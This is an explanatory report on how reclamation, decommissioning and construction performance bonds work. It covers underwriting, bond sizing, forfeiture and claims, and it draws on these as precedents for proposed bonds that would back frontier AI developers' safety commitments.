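# Reclamation, decommissioning and performance bonds as precedents for AI safety bonds

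## What a bond guarantees, and why regulators ask for one

Financial assurance is any arrangement meant to ensure that money is available to meet an obligation if the responsible party fails to meet it. In the United States, coal mine operators, nuclear reactor owners and contractors on federal buildings must provide it. Its most familiar form is the bond.

Reclamation means restoring mined land and water to the condition the law requires. Regulators need a bond for it because a coal company earns its revenue while it digs, but much of the cost of reclamation comes after the last coal has left the site. The company must then show for five more years, or ten in dry areas, that the new vegetation has established itself. By then it may be insolvent, or solvent but unwilling to spend money on a mine that no longer earns any.

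GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a small case in Utah that followed this course. An operator stopped mining a site in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. In 2014 state officials recalculated the cost of reclamation and asked for about $195,000 on top of the $445,000 of assurance they already held. The operator never provided it. In 2017 the state collected the $445,000, which an official expected to be enough for the work despite the 2014 estimate. Without any assurance, the state would have had to pursue a bankrupt company for the whole amount.

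### Three parties and a ceiling

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.001 Definitions*, part of the rules for US government purchasing, defines a bond as having three parties. The principal owes the performance. The obligee is owed that performance and can claim on the bond. If the principal defaults, the surety, usually an insurer, pays the obligee's loss up to a stated maximum, called the penal sum.

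Suppose a town hires a builder to put up a library for $500,000, and a surety issues a performance bond with a penal sum of $500,000. Despite its name, the penal sum is a cap on compensation, not a penalty. The builder collapses after the town has paid $300,000. The town still has the remaining $200,000, but the cheapest replacement builder would charge $280,000 to finish. The surety owes the town its $80,000 loss, not the full $500,000, and can then demand that $80,000 from the original builder. If the replacement had charged $800,000, the town would have lost $600,000. The surety would have paid $500,000 of that, and the town would have borne the other $100,000.

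A bond differs from insurance because the surety has a right to recover its losses from the principal. An insurer collects premiums from many customers, expects some of them to suffer losses, and bears those losses itself. A surety expects the principal to repay whatever it pays out, so its decision to issue a bond resembles a bank's decision to lend. *Miller Act*, from the contractors' association AGC, also uses the language of lending, describing how underwriters weigh a construction firm's "capacity, character, and capital" before deciding how much "surety credit" to extend. However, a principal that has defaulted because it is bankrupt can repay little, so the surety bears the loss.

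A bond commits money before a breach occurs. To collect a fine, the regulator must first find a breach and impose the penalty, then collect it from whatever the company has left. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Bond and Insurance Requirements for Surface Coal Mining and Reclamation Operations* (1983), as in force in July 2026, requires a coal company to file its bond after the regulator approves its permit application but before the regulator issues the permit. The company may not disturb any land until the regulator has accepted the bond.

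Fines have paid for very little reclamation. GAO found that from fiscal year 2012 through 2017, the federal coal regulator made about $2.8 million in civil penalties available to states for sites where the assurance had fallen short. State and federal regulators held about $10.2 billion of assurances in 2017. The comparison is loose, since the first figure covers one narrow use and the second is a stock of guarantees that regulators may never need to collect. Even so, penalties on that scale could not replace bonds.

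Regulators want a bond to influence how an operator behaves, as well as to pay if the operator fails to meet its obligations. The federal coal rules in the Code of Federal Regulations let a state design its own bonding system if the system makes enough money available to finish the reclamation plan at any site in default and gives the operator "a substantial economic incentive" to comply. The rules do not define that phrase. A guarantee from a rich third party may pay for the whole clean-up but give an operator who expects never to repay the guarantor little reason to comply.

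### The forms of assurance, from strongest to weakest

Regulators accept several kinds of assurance, which differ most in what remains after the principal fails. The table orders them on that basis alone, assuming each is large enough to cover the full cost.

| Form | What it is | What the obligee holds if the principal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collateral bond | A bond backed by assets given to the obligee, such as cash, securities or a letter of credit | The assets, or a bank's promise to pay on demand |
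| Trust fund | Money held outside the principal's control and reserved for the obligation | Whatever the fund has accumulated |
| Surety bond | A third party's guarantee, up to the penal sum | A claim on a company that is still in business |
| Bond pool | A shared fund, fed by fees from many operators, that tops up bonds set below the full cost | The smaller bond, plus access to what the pool contains |
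| Parent guarantee | A parent company's promise to pay if its subsidiary does not | A claim on a company tied to the one that failed |
| Self-bond | The company's own promise to pay, accepted on the strength of its accounts, with no third party or collateral | A claim on the failed company itself |

Collateral comes first because the obligee doesn't have to persuade anyone to pay. A coal regulator holds the securities an operator deposits and counts them at market value, less a margin for legal fees, selling costs and falls in price. A letter of credit is a bank's promise, irrevocable during its term, to pay when the regulator presents a notice of forfeiture. Forfeiture means that the obligee collects on a bond after the principal has defaulted. Land is the weakest collateral on the list, since the regulator holds a first mortgage and must still find a buyer. A trust fund also consists of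 real assets, but it usually fills over many years, so it would be only partly funded if the operator failed early.

A surety bond protects the regulator only if the surety can honour it. If the surety becomes insolvent or loses its licence, the coal rules treat the operator as having no bond. The operator then has up to 90 days to find a replacement, after which it must stop extracting coal and start reclaiming if it has found none. Some officials and industry representatives told GAO that a surety company's finances had sometimes been hard to judge. The regulator may let the surety do the reclamation itself instead of paying.

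Bond pools and parent guarantees have a different weakness. Whatever ruined the principal may also hurt its backers. In a typical pool, an operator posts a fixed amount per acre, which may be less than the reclamation will cost, and pays a fee on each ton of coal. GAO counted six states with pools or similar systems in 2017. Because the fees come from coal companies, a slump in coal can cause more failures and cut the pool's income at the same time. A parent company is often in the same market as its subsidiary and sometimes shares its debts.

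US coal law does not separate parent guarantees from self-bonds as sharply as the table does. In 1988 the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE) revised its definition of a self-bond to include a promise by any corporate guarantor, if the mining company also signs. The parent guarantee still ranks higher in the table because a second company's assets add some security if that company survives. A self-bond without a guarantor gives the obligee only a fixed sum to claim, beyond the operator's existing legal duty to reclaim. GAO judged that self-bonds carry a relatively high financial risk to government and need relatively more oversight than other forms. This concern had become pressing after three of the largest US coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

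Safer forms of assurance tend to cost the company more. Cash on deposit is capital that the company cannot use, while a self-bond ties up no capital. In 2017, surety bonds made up about 76 per cent by value ($7.8 billion) of the assurances that coal regulators held, and collateral bonds and self-bonds made up about 12 per cent each. A safer form can also protect the public less if the amount is too small. For example, $10 million in cash against a $50 million obligation leaves the public worse off than a sound surety bond for the full amount.

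### Three regimes and their origins

Federal construction has the oldest of the three regimes. When Congress passed the Heard Act in 1894, contractors were already giving the government what the Supreme Court called "the usual penal bond" in *United States Daniel Hill v. American Surety Company of New York*. The Act extended that bond to protect the people who supplied labour and materials. *Overview of the Miller Act Subcontractor Protection in Federal Projects* (Allman and Luckey, 1997) traces the Act to protests by subcontractors and suppliers who could not collect their debts. They could have placed a lien on a private building, but not on federal property. The Heard Act served them poorly. After a 1905 amendment, a supplier had to prove that its goods had gone entirely into the work, and it could not sue until six months after the work was complete. Congress replaced the Act with the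 Miller Act on 24 August 1935, at first for contracts above $2,000 (*United States v. Irwin*, 1942). Contractors now give a performance bond, which secures completion of the work for the government, and a payment bond, which secures the bills of subcontractors and suppliers. They must furnish both before the government awards a contract of more than $100,000 (U.S. Code, *Bonds*, 2023).

Coal came next, with the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. Congress had found that mining companies had disturbed a substantial area of land and done little or no reclamation, causing social and economic harm to people nearby. The bond secures completion of the reclamation plan that the regulator approves with the permit. The operator must generally return the land to roughly its original contour, replant it and meet water quality standards. The mines that companies abandoned before the Act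 show what happens without assurance. By September 2017 the public programme for those sites had spent about $3.9 billion, and GAO estimated that the remaining work would cost at least $10.2 billion. A fee on coal production funds part of the programme, so companies still mining are helping to pay for the reclamation of sites that others abandoned.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued its decommissioning rule on 27 June 1988 to make sure that owners would decommission nuclear plants safely and on time, and would have the funds to do so. Decommissioning means taking a plant out of service and reducing its radioactivity until its licence can end. The rule covers only radiological work. Reactor owners rely mainly on decommissioning trust funds. NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) put the total in those funds at about $84 billion for the 94 operating reactors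 at the end of 2024, with another $11.5 billion for 23 reactors already in decommissioning. A parent guarantee is one way to cover a temporary shortfall in a fund. The NRC tightened its rules in 2011 to prevent "legacy sites", whose owners cannot finish decommissioning for technical or financial reasons.

### Safety frameworks and AI safety bonds

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make promises that may become expensive later. Most of these promises are in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and which safeguards it will apply at given levels of capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. Many of the promises are conditional. In an example from the *International AI Safety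 Report 2026*, a developer that finds its model can give novices meaningful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons must add security measures, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment adds that the developer should delay deployment, or development itself, if the safeguards are not ready. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, though companies write the frameworks themselves. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation found that each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around" its own commitments.

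An AI safety bond is money or a guarantee that an AI developer would lose if it broke a stated safety commitment. The developer would be the principal, and the commitment would take the place of the reclamation plan or the building contract. As of 6 December 2026, there was no public record of any frontier developer posting one.

The closest equivalents in AI are proposals, and they work differently. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money, a developer pays them an estimated 10 to 14 per cent of it a year, and the investors lose some or all of it if a defined disaster occurs. Five developers might support an initial fund of $350 million to $500 million. The plan would charge a developer more if its audited safety practices were worse, but the money at stake belongs to the investors, and they lose it only if a disaster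 occurs. A developer could abandon its whole safety framework and, as long as no disaster followed, face only a higher annual payment. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the frontier companies it insures, which would put their own money at risk and enforce standards among them. It resembles a bond pool more than a surety bond.

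## How a surety backs a construction contract, from underwriting to claim

Suppose a private hospital hires a contractor to build a new wing for $50 million and asks for a performance bond in the full amount. The hospital is the obligee and the contractor is the principal. Before a surety signs, it wants to know whether the contractor can build the wing while finishing its other projects.

### What the surety examines

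NASBP's *9 Things Savvy Owners Should Know About Surety Bonds* (2024), a leaflet from the trade association for agents who arrange bonds, lists what a surety requires of a contractor. The contractor needs good references, experience that matches the job, the right equipment or a way to get it, a clean credit history, a bank line of credit and enough financial strength to support the work.

To judge that strength, the surety reads the contractor's accounts, and how much it will guarantee depends partly on who prepared them. According to Construction Magazine's *What Do Sureties Look for in Financial Statements*, accounts the contractor prepares itself normally support about $2 million of bonded work, and compiled accounts, which an outside accountant assembles without checking, support about $3 million. Beyond that, a surety generally wants reviewed accounts, which the accountant has tested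 to a limited degree. Full audits are for very large programmes and complicated companies.

Annual accounts cover a year that has ended, so the surety also asks for a work-in-progress schedule, a table showing each unfinished job's price, cost so far, expected cost to finish and amount billed. Underwriters check it for overbilling. A contractor that has billed for 70 per cent of a job after building 60 per cent of it is holding cash that it will need later. UFG Insurance's *How contractors can maximize their bonding capacity with a WIP schedule* (2026) explains that the underwriter wants to confirm that this cash is still available. A contractor that has spent it on equipment, real estate or large bonuses may struggle to get its next bond. According to IRMI's *Surety Bonds Explained*, underwriters also ask how the firm would staff its current and new projects at the same time.

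The surety then sets one limit for any single job and another for all the contractor's work together. Construction Magazine gives a rule of thumb of roughly 8 to 12 times adjusted working capital for the single-job limit and roughly 12 to 20 times tangible net worth for the overall limit. Adjusted working capital is the assets that will soon turn into cash minus the bills due soon, after the underwriter has excluded doubtful items. A contractor with $5 million of adjusted working capital could therefore have a single-job limit of $40 million to $60 million, and the hospital wing falls within that range. If its tangible net worth were $8 million, its overall limit could be $96 million to $160 million.

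### The premium and the indemnity agreement

NASBP says premiums range from 0.5 to 3 per cent of the contract price, and that many are around 1 per cent. For the hospital wing, 1 per cent is $500,000. The contractor usually includes the premium in its bid, so the hospital ends up paying for the bond.

Asking for a smaller bond generally doesn't save an owner money, according to a digest of transit construction law from the National Academies Press. Sureties base their charge on the contract price, whatever the penal sum, because they underwrite every bond as though the whole contract could fail.

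In return for the bond, the contractor signs a general indemnity agreement, promising to repay the surety for any loss. The surety usually wants the same promise from the firm's owners. Owners are not normally liable for their company's debts, but one who has signed the indemnity may have to repay the surety out of savings or by selling a house. Underwriters therefore also check the owners' personal credit. Construction Executive's *Prove It* quotes an adviser who says that poor personal credit is sometimes the main reason a contractor cannot get a bond. Personal indemnity suits a firm with a few owners, but the shareholders of a large listed company do not sign one.

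The agreement also protects the surety before it has paid anything. The American Bar Association's *Bond Default Manual* covers several common clauses. A collateral deposit clause lets the surety demand security once it expects a loss, and a books and records clause lets it inspect the accounts. An assignment clause lets it take over the contractor's rights, such as the right to money still due on the job.

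### Why a surety aims at almost no losses

Surety underwriters want projects on which they "will never be asked to perform", according to Insurance Journal's *What Surety Underwriters Review on Your Bond Applications and Construction Contracts* (2022), because their premiums can cover few losses. Underwriting expenses have historically taken about half of the premium, based on figures from the rating agency AM Best in Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End* (2026). That would leave about $250,000 of the hospital wing's $500,000 premium for losses and profit. A single $8 million loss would use up that amount from 32 such bonds, unless the surety recovered some of the loss from the contractor.

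Sureties keep their losses low relative to premiums. The Baldwin Group's *2026 Surety and SDI mid-year state of the market* (2026), a broker's report, puts US surety premiums at $3.13 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 9.6 per cent on a year earlier. Losses were 23.8 per cent of premium, up from 20.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. AM Best's ratio for the first nine months of 2025 was 20.5 per cent, down from 24.9 per cent a year earlier, so the latest figure is within the recent range. The industry's net profit margin in 2024 was 45.6 per cent, the highest since 2014. These figures include other surety business, such as court and licence bonds, so the loss ratio for construction alone may differ.

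Contractors as a group are much riskier than those loss ratios suggest. Arizona Department of Transportation's *Importance Of Surety Bonds* (2019), an industry brochure, cites a count of 1,021,350 US contractors operating in 2014, of which 722,281 were still in business in 2016, and calls this a failure rate of 29.3 per cent. That rate overstates the risk to project owners, since some firms will have closed or merged without leaving a job unfinished. Even so, a surety that bonded contractors without screening them could hardly survive on premiums of 1 per cent of the contract price.

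Screening protects the owner before anything goes wrong, but it also keeps some firms out of the market. According to the National Academies Press digest, the Federal Transit Administration discourages unnecessary bonding because it raises costs and restricts competition, especially from disadvantaged businesses. NASBP says that contractors are more likely to complete bonded projects because of the indemnity they have signed. Testing that claim would require studies comparing bonded with unbonded projects.

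### The federal rules in force

Unlike the hospital, which chose to ask for a bond, a federal agency usually has to require one. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.102-1 General* (2026) applies the Miller Act's requirement of performance and payment bonds to construction contracts above $150,000, a higher threshold than the $100,000 in the Act. For contracts between $35,000 and $150,000, the agency only has to protect subcontractors and suppliers. It selects at least two acceptable methods, such as a payment bond or a letter of credit, and the contractor provides one.

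The penal sum of the performance bond must equal the original contract price plus any later increase in that price, unless the contracting officer decides that a smaller amount will protect the government. The payment bond must be at least as large as the performance bond.

Screening begins even earlier, with the bid. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 28 requires bidders for bonded work to submit a bid guarantee, a security that assures the agency that the winner will sign the contract and provide the bonds. The guarantee must be at least 20 per cent of the bid, capped at $3 million, so a $50 million bid for a federal building would need a $3 million guarantee. In sealed bidding, the agency must reject a bid without the guarantee, with a few exceptions. A contractor that cannot find a surety or provide other acceptable security cannot compete, however low its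 price.

The government also screens the sureties. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.202 Acceptability of corporate sureties* (2026), a corporate surety must appear on a Treasury list known as Circular 570. The current list, in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026), took effect on 1 August 2026, and its certificates expire the following July. The Treasury reviews each company's finances and sets an underwriting limit for each bond. A surety may write a bond above its limit if it covers the excess, for example through reinsurance or by sharing the bond with another surety. Federal Register (2022) traces the limit to a 1906 Treasury circular, which barred sureties from underwriting any one risk above 10 per cent of their paid-up capital and surplus without satisfactory reinsurance.

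Skyward Specialty (2026), one company on the list, advertises a Treasury limit of $87.2 million and single bonds of up to $75 million, so it could write a $50 million bond alone. The Treasury limit guards against one very large loss but does not cap the total of a surety's bonds. A surety could keep every bond within the limit and still fail if many of its principals defaulted together. Some sureties that backed mines have failed.

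### From default to claim

Halfway through the second year, the hospital's contractor falls behind and stops paying its subcontractors. What the hospital must do next depends on the wording of the bond. The American Institute of Architects (AIA) publishes some of the most common forms, including the A312 performance bond. Federal projects use a government form instead. Shahinian and Kantar, in *Bond, Contractual and Statutory Provisions and the General Agreement of Indemnity*, set out the steps in the 2010 edition of the A312:

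1. The owner notifies the contractor and the surety that it is considering declaring a default. The owner may ask for a meeting in the notice. If it does not, the surety has five business days to request one. The three parties may agree to give the contractor more time, and the owner can still declare a default later.
2. The owner declares the default, terminates the contract and notifies the surety.
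3. The owner agrees to pay the balance of the contract price to the surety, or to the contractor that will finish the work.

The surety's obligation arises only if the owner is not itself in default. Under the 1984 edition, which Shahinian and Kantar describe as still in common use, an owner that skipped the first notice often lost its claim. Under the 2010 edition, a missing notice reduces the surety's obligation only to the extent that the surety can show the omission harmed it. The owner must still declare the contractor in default, terminate the contract and promise to pay the balance of the contract price.

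If the hospital, as owner, ends the contract without following its termination procedure, the hospital may be in breach and the surety may have a defence. Some contracts also let an owner terminate for its own convenience, without alleging fault. The surety then owes nothing, because there has been no default.

Owners therefore tend to complain for a long time before they terminate, and complaints do not trigger the bond. *L & A Contracting Company v. Southern Concrete Services, Inc* (Wisdom, 1994), a federal appeals case, concerned a subcontractor, Southern, that supplied concrete for a bridge in Florida. Its deliveries were slow and its concrete was poor. In May 1987 the main contractor, L & A, wrote that Southern had breached the contract and had five days to fix the problems, and sent the surety a copy. The work improved, and in August L & A told the surety that Southern was performing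 satisfactorily, but the problems later returned. In January 1988 L & A asked the surety to "take the necessary steps to fulfill this contract". The surety did nothing, and Southern finished the job in May.

The trial court held Southern and the surety liable for $642,269. The appeals court upheld the award against Southern but overturned it against the surety. The bond, which was not an A312, applied only if Southern was in default and L & A had declared the default. None of the letters to Southern and the surety contained the word "default". Judge Wisdom wrote that a declaration must be "clear, direct, and unequivocal". The obligee must tell the surety that the principal has committed a material breach, that the obligee regards the contract as terminated, and that the surety must start to perform immediately.

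According to the opinion, the rule is this strict because a surety needs to know whether the obligee has declared a default. If the surety steps in before the declaration, its own principal may sue it for interfering in the contract. After the declaration, it owes immediate duties to the obligee. Courts usually resolve an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, but they read bonds more narrowly because the obligee normally chooses the wording.

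A claim can also fail because the obligee acts too late. In a later case before the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, the bond could not extend past 30 May 2003. The court found no evidence that the obligee had declared a default and terminated the contract by then, and the obligee's letter giving notice of default was dated June 2004.

### What the surety owes

Suppose that the hospital follows the procedure correctly. The wing is 60 per cent complete, the hospital has paid $30 million, and $20 million of the price is unpaid. Finishing will cost $28 million, because a new contractor must take over a half-built site and correct some of the existing work. The surety owes the difference:

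$28 million − $20 million = $8 million

The hospital still pays the $50 million in total that it originally agreed to pay. Delay costs and legal fees are extra, and the surety owes them only if the bond covers them. In the Florida case, the bond did not mention delay, and the court refused to add coverage for it.

The A312 lets the surety choose how to meet its obligation. The table applies each choice to the hospital wing.

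| The surety's choice | Who finishes the wing | Where the money goes | Who bears a cost above $28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance the original contractor, if the hospital consents | The original contractor | The surety adds $8 million to the hospital's $20 million | The surety, if the contractor cannot |
| Complete the work itself | A contractor that the surety hires | The hospital pays the surety $20 million and the surety spends $28 million | The surety |
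| Find a replacement | A new contractor, under contract to the hospital | The hospital pays $28 million and the surety gives it $8 million | The new contractor, if its price is fixed |
| Pay | Whomever the hospital hires | The surety pays the hospital $8 million | The hospital, if it has accepted the payment as final |

The surety may instead deny the claim, in whole or in part, if it gives its reasons. The hospital must then sue or settle.

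The penal sum caps the surety's payment at $50 million, but Shahinian and Kantar warn that under some bond forms and in some jurisdictions, a surety that chooses to complete the work itself gives up this cap. A surety that suspects contamination on a site may therefore prefer to pay rather than complete the work.

After paying a claim, the surety seeks reimbursement from the people who signed the indemnity agreement. In *Fidelity & Deposit Co. v. Douglas Asphalt Company* (Eleventh Circuit, 2009), Georgia's transport department had terminated a highway contractor for default. Two sureties spent $15,424,798 to remedy the default, then sought to recover the money.

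### Conditional bonds and payment on demand

A performance bond is conditional, since the surety pays only if the principal has defaulted and the obligee has met the bond's terms. Under an on-demand guarantee, the bank or other guarantor pays when the obligee presents a written demand in the agreed form, without investigating whether the demand is justified. The usual American version is a standby letter of credit.

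Under a conditional bond, the surety keeps the money while the obligee tries to prove a default. A letter of credit lets the obligee take the money at once, and a contractor that disputes the default must try to get it back. Proving a claim against a surety can be slow and expensive. The Baldwin Group reports that sureties' defence costs have risen substantially as a share of premium because more claims now involve long negotiations and litigation.

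A letter of credit pays on demand, but the bank wants collateral, preferably liquid assets, so letters of credit in construction typically cover only 5 to 10 per cent of the contract price, according to the National Academies Press digest. For the hospital wing, 10 per cent is $5 million. With that and the unpaid $20 million, the hospital would still be $3 million short of the cost of finishing. It would also have to find the new contractor itself.

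The contractor could not provide a larger letter of credit to close the gap, because even $5 million of collateral would equal all of its working capital. The bond can be ten times as large because the surety relies on its study of the contractor and on the indemnity instead of collateral. A bank that holds enough collateral has no reason to check whether the contractor can build. The bank charges about 1 per cent of the amount covered each year, or $50,000 here, and most letters run for one year at a time. If nobody renews the letter, the protection ends, even if the work is unfinished.

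The digest concludes that letters of credit are generally better for securing payments and surety bonds more reliable for securing performance. Its comparison table comes from the Surety Information Office, an industry body, but the difference in coverage follows from the collateral that banks require. Some obligees try to get the advantages of both by rewriting the bond so that the surety must perform as soon as it receives a claim and can dispute the termination only afterwards.

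### What the arrangement depends on

A surety can price the hospital's bond because drawings and specifications describe the finished wing. The same documents later show what the contractor has left undone. *Scope of Work* (2021), a paper from the law firm Dinsmore, suggests that establishing the scope correctly may be the most important part of a surety's investigation, since an incomplete scope leads replacement contractors to submit incomplete bids. Sureties are less willing to commit without a description of the work. On design-build projects, where one firm both designs and builds, the detailed drawings may not exist when the surety must decide. According to the National Academies Press digest, such projects may be unable to get bonds for their full value.

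The owner's role matters as much as the documents. The hospital pays in stages as work progresses, so it has reason to inspect each stage, and it notices delays because it needs the building. It also controls the unpaid balance, which covers $20 million of the $28 million needed to finish. If the hospital had properly paid $35 million before the default, the balance would be $15 million and the surety's share would rise from $8 million to $13 million.

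Another firm must also be able to finish the job. Unless the original contractor stays on, the surety or the hospital has to hire a replacement. The surety can estimate its loss because several firms will quote a price for the remaining work.

Federal purchasing rules generally bar agencies from requiring performance bonds outside construction, although agencies may require them to protect the government's interest, for instance when they make substantial payments before delivery begins. The penal sum is easy to set in construction because the contractor has already named a price for the whole job, and the bond matches that price.

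## How mine reclamation bonds are sized, and why they fall short

To set a reclamation bond, a regulator must estimate, before the mine exists, what a contractor would charge to restore the site. The mining company expects to do this work with its own machines and staff, but if it defaults, the regulator will have to hire a contractor.

OSMRE's *Handbook for Calculation of Reclamation Bond Amounts* (2020) sets out the federal method. OSMRE's directive *Calculating Reclamation Bond Amounts* (2021) adopts the handbook as guidance for mines on federal land and in states where OSMRE runs the coal programme. States with their own programmes may use another method if the bond would pay for the whole reclamation plan.

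### The calculation

The estimator uses the mining and reclamation plans in the permit application to find the point when reclamation would cost the most. Often this is when the disturbed area is largest, or when the most spoil (the rock and earth dug out to reach the coal) has to go back into the pit. Hauling a huge volume a short distance can cost more than hauling a small volume a long way, so the estimator may have to price several points to find the most expensive one.

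Some of the assumptions are deliberately cautious. The regulator assumes that the pits will have flooded by the time the contractor arrives, and that the contractor cannot use any of the mining company's equipment. It does not count the resale value of abandoned buildings or machines. It considers the company's own cost estimate but does not rely on it.

One of the handbook's examples is a mine in Crawford County, Kansas, with a permit for 115 acres. Mining moves north in a series of long pits. The worst point for reclamation comes about midway, when one of the longest pits lies open across prime farmland, four ridges of spoil stand behind it, and nobody has replanted any of the land.

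Earthmoving makes up 95 per cent of the direct cost, and the largest task is filling the pit with about 569,000 cubic yards of loose spoil. A scraper, which scoops up earth, carries it and spreads it, holds 29 cubic yards and makes a round trip in 2.63 minutes. Allowing for delays, it works 45 minutes in each hour and moves about 495 cubic yards. Filling the pit therefore takes about 1,150 scraper-hours. The estimator multiplies those hours by the hourly cost of the machine and its operator, then does the same for the bulldozers and other equipment. Replacing the soil adds more hours, because the prime farmland needs 48 inches of topsoil and subsoil, while the other land needs 6.

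Replanting 40.5 acres at $777 an acre costs $31,469. The estimator adds $9,441, assuming 30 per cent of the first planting will fail. The rest of the bond consists of percentages added to these direct costs.

| Item | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Earthmoving | Machine hours multiplied by hourly costs | $866,528 |
| Revegetation | First planting and 30 per cent reseeding | $40,909 |
| **Direct cost** | | **$907,437** |
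| Inflation | 13.32 per cent of direct cost | $120,871 |
| **Direct cost after inflation** | | **$1,028,308** |
| Mobilisation (moving equipment to and from the site) | 5 per cent | $51,415 |
| Contingencies | 3 per cent | $30,849 |
| Redesign of the plans | 5 per cent | $51,415 |
| Project management | 5 per cent | $51,415 |
| Contractor's overhead | 13 per cent | $133,680 |
| Contractor's profit | 7 per cent | $71,981 |
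| **Bond** (differs from the sum by $1 because of rounding) | | **$1,419,064** |

The bond is 56 per cent larger than the direct cost. A solvent mining company could do the work for less, since it has machines on site and does not have to pay another firm's profit. If the estimate is right, the company loses more by forfeiting the bond than by reclaiming the land.

The inflation figure comes from the rise in a construction cost index between 2014 and 2019. The estimate therefore assumes that prices will rise as fast over the next five years as they did over the last five. If they rise faster, the bond will be too small until the next review. Regulators may instead leave inflation out and recalculate the bond on a fixed schedule.

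Estimators also have some discretion over the percentages. In another of the handbook's examples, a 160-acre mine with a bond of $523,608, the estimator allows 12 per cent for profit and 7.3 per cent for redesign because the job is small, although the handbook's ranges only go up to 10 per cent and 6 per cent. The estimator also uses 15 per cent for overhead, while the handbook's table gives 13 per cent for a site of that size. Together these choices add about $18,000 to the bond.

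The regulator can reduce the bond as the company completes the work. After the company has filled the pits, graded the land and controlled the drainage, the regulator may release up to 60 per cent of the bond, or about $851,000 for the Kansas mine. If the unfinished work would cost more than the remaining 40 per cent, the regulator must keep enough to cover it. It releases the rest only when the company has met every requirement and the waiting period for the new vegetation has ended.

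### How often bonds have been enough

The best national evidence comes from GAO, which asked regulators about forfeitures between July 2007 and June 2016. Operators forfeited more than 450 financial assurances in that period. The forfeited amount covered the required reclamation in about 52 per cent of cases and fell short in about 22 per cent. In the other 26 per cent, regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough, partly because a site can take many years to reclaim. The share of shortfalls could therefore be from about 22 to 48 per cent.

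These percentages exclude forfeitures that involved bond pools, where the operator's own bond is not meant to cover the full cost. The omission is large because most of the forfeitures came from Kentucky, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, and Kentucky and West Virginia have pools. GAO also did not ask how large the shortfalls were, so a site that needed slightly more than its bond counts the same as one that needed ten times its bond.

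An earlier federal review, conducted by OSMRE in 2010, checked the bond calculations for a sample of permits in 23 states. In 10 of those states, at least one sampled permit had a bond that OSMRE could not confirm was adequate. Some states had made errors in their methods, and some reclamation plans contained too little information to price the work. The review led to corrections, but it did not find that most bonds in those 10 states were too small.

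Pennsylvania had not based its bonds on the actual size of the areas that companies excavated. In August 2014 it agreed with OSMRE to recalculate the bond for every active mine. By February 2017 it had finished the recalculations and collected the extra assurance for all but two mines, which it was still pursuing in October.

Kentucky's method left out some costs, such as moving equipment to and from the site. The state agreed to a correction plan in February 2011, but in May 2012 OSMRE concluded that the proposed changes would still not raise enough money. The agency began to revoke Kentucky's authority over this part of its coal programme. Kentucky then raised its minimum bonds and required its regulator to review bond amounts every two years. OSMRE was still reviewing some of the changes in 2018, eight years after the original finding.

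### Why the estimates turn out too low

**Omitted costs.** The error in Kentucky can also occur in federal estimates. OSMRE found that the bond for a mine on Navajo land left out several costs, including mobilisation. The operator had omitted them from its estimate, and OSMRE had not noticed at the time. Correcting the omissions and allowing for inflation added $5.7 million to the bond, which the operator provided.

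In the Kansas example, leaving out mobilisation would reduce the bond by less than 4 per cent. An error in the amount of earth to move would have a larger effect, because most of the percentages in the estimate are calculated from the cost of earthmoving. If earthmoving cost a fifth more than estimated, the bond would be about $271,000 too small.

OSMRE's calculation assumes that the operator always complies with its plans and permit, even though OSMRE calls its estimate a "worst-case scenario". The bond therefore covers the point when reclamation would cost the most at a mine that follows the rules. An operator that runs out of money may already have broken those rules by disturbing more land than the permit allows or falling behind on reclamation that it should have done while mining.

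Mines that remove a whole mountaintop can cost more to reclaim than planned. Under the plan, the company removes the entire summit, leaving no highwall, the cliff that mining cuts into a slope. If the company stops halfway, a contractor may have to rip or blast away a remaining highwall. The contingency allowance for unforeseeable events is typically only 3 to 5 per cent of direct costs, so it could not cover a large departure from the plan.

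Inspections can catch reclamation problems while the operator can still pay. In Tennessee, an OSMRE inspector found that a company had left a regraded slope too steep, and the agency determined that the company needed to provide another $272,000 of assurance.

Mining can expose minerals to air and water, producing acid drainage that may need treatment for decades. The original bond does not include this cost, because federal law bars a regulator from approving a permit if it expects the mine to cause long-term water pollution. The regulator therefore collects nothing in advance to treat pollution it fails to predict.

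If pollution appears, the regulator must increase the bond. By then the mine may be near the end of its life and the operator may not have the money. Even a solvent operator may have trouble finding a suitable bond. The Interstate Mining Compact Commission, which represents state mining regulators, told GAO that surety bonds are designed for shorter, well-defined obligations. A surety would have difficulty pricing a promise to treat water indefinitely.

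A trust fund suits this obligation better because it can pay for treatment out of its investment income. If treatment costs $100,000 a year and the fund earns 4 per cent a year after inflation, $2.5 million would pay for it indefinitely. Pennsylvania and the federal programme in Tennessee both allow operators to set up such funds. However, the operator still has to raise the money after the regulator has discovered the problem.

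Bonds can fall short because regulators demand increases too late. OSMRE and several states review bond amounts at least every two and a half years, and when a change in the mining plan affects the cost of reclamation. In 2017 Wyoming, which reviews its bonds every year, cut one mine's bond by almost $35 million because fuel had become cheaper and the mine could share the cost of equipment with a neighbour. If fuel prices rise again, the regulator will have to get the operator to increase the bond.

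Raising a bond helps only if the operator can pay the increase. In the Utah case, the state asked for $195,000 on top of the $445,000 bond only after the operator had gone bankrupt, and it never received the extra money.

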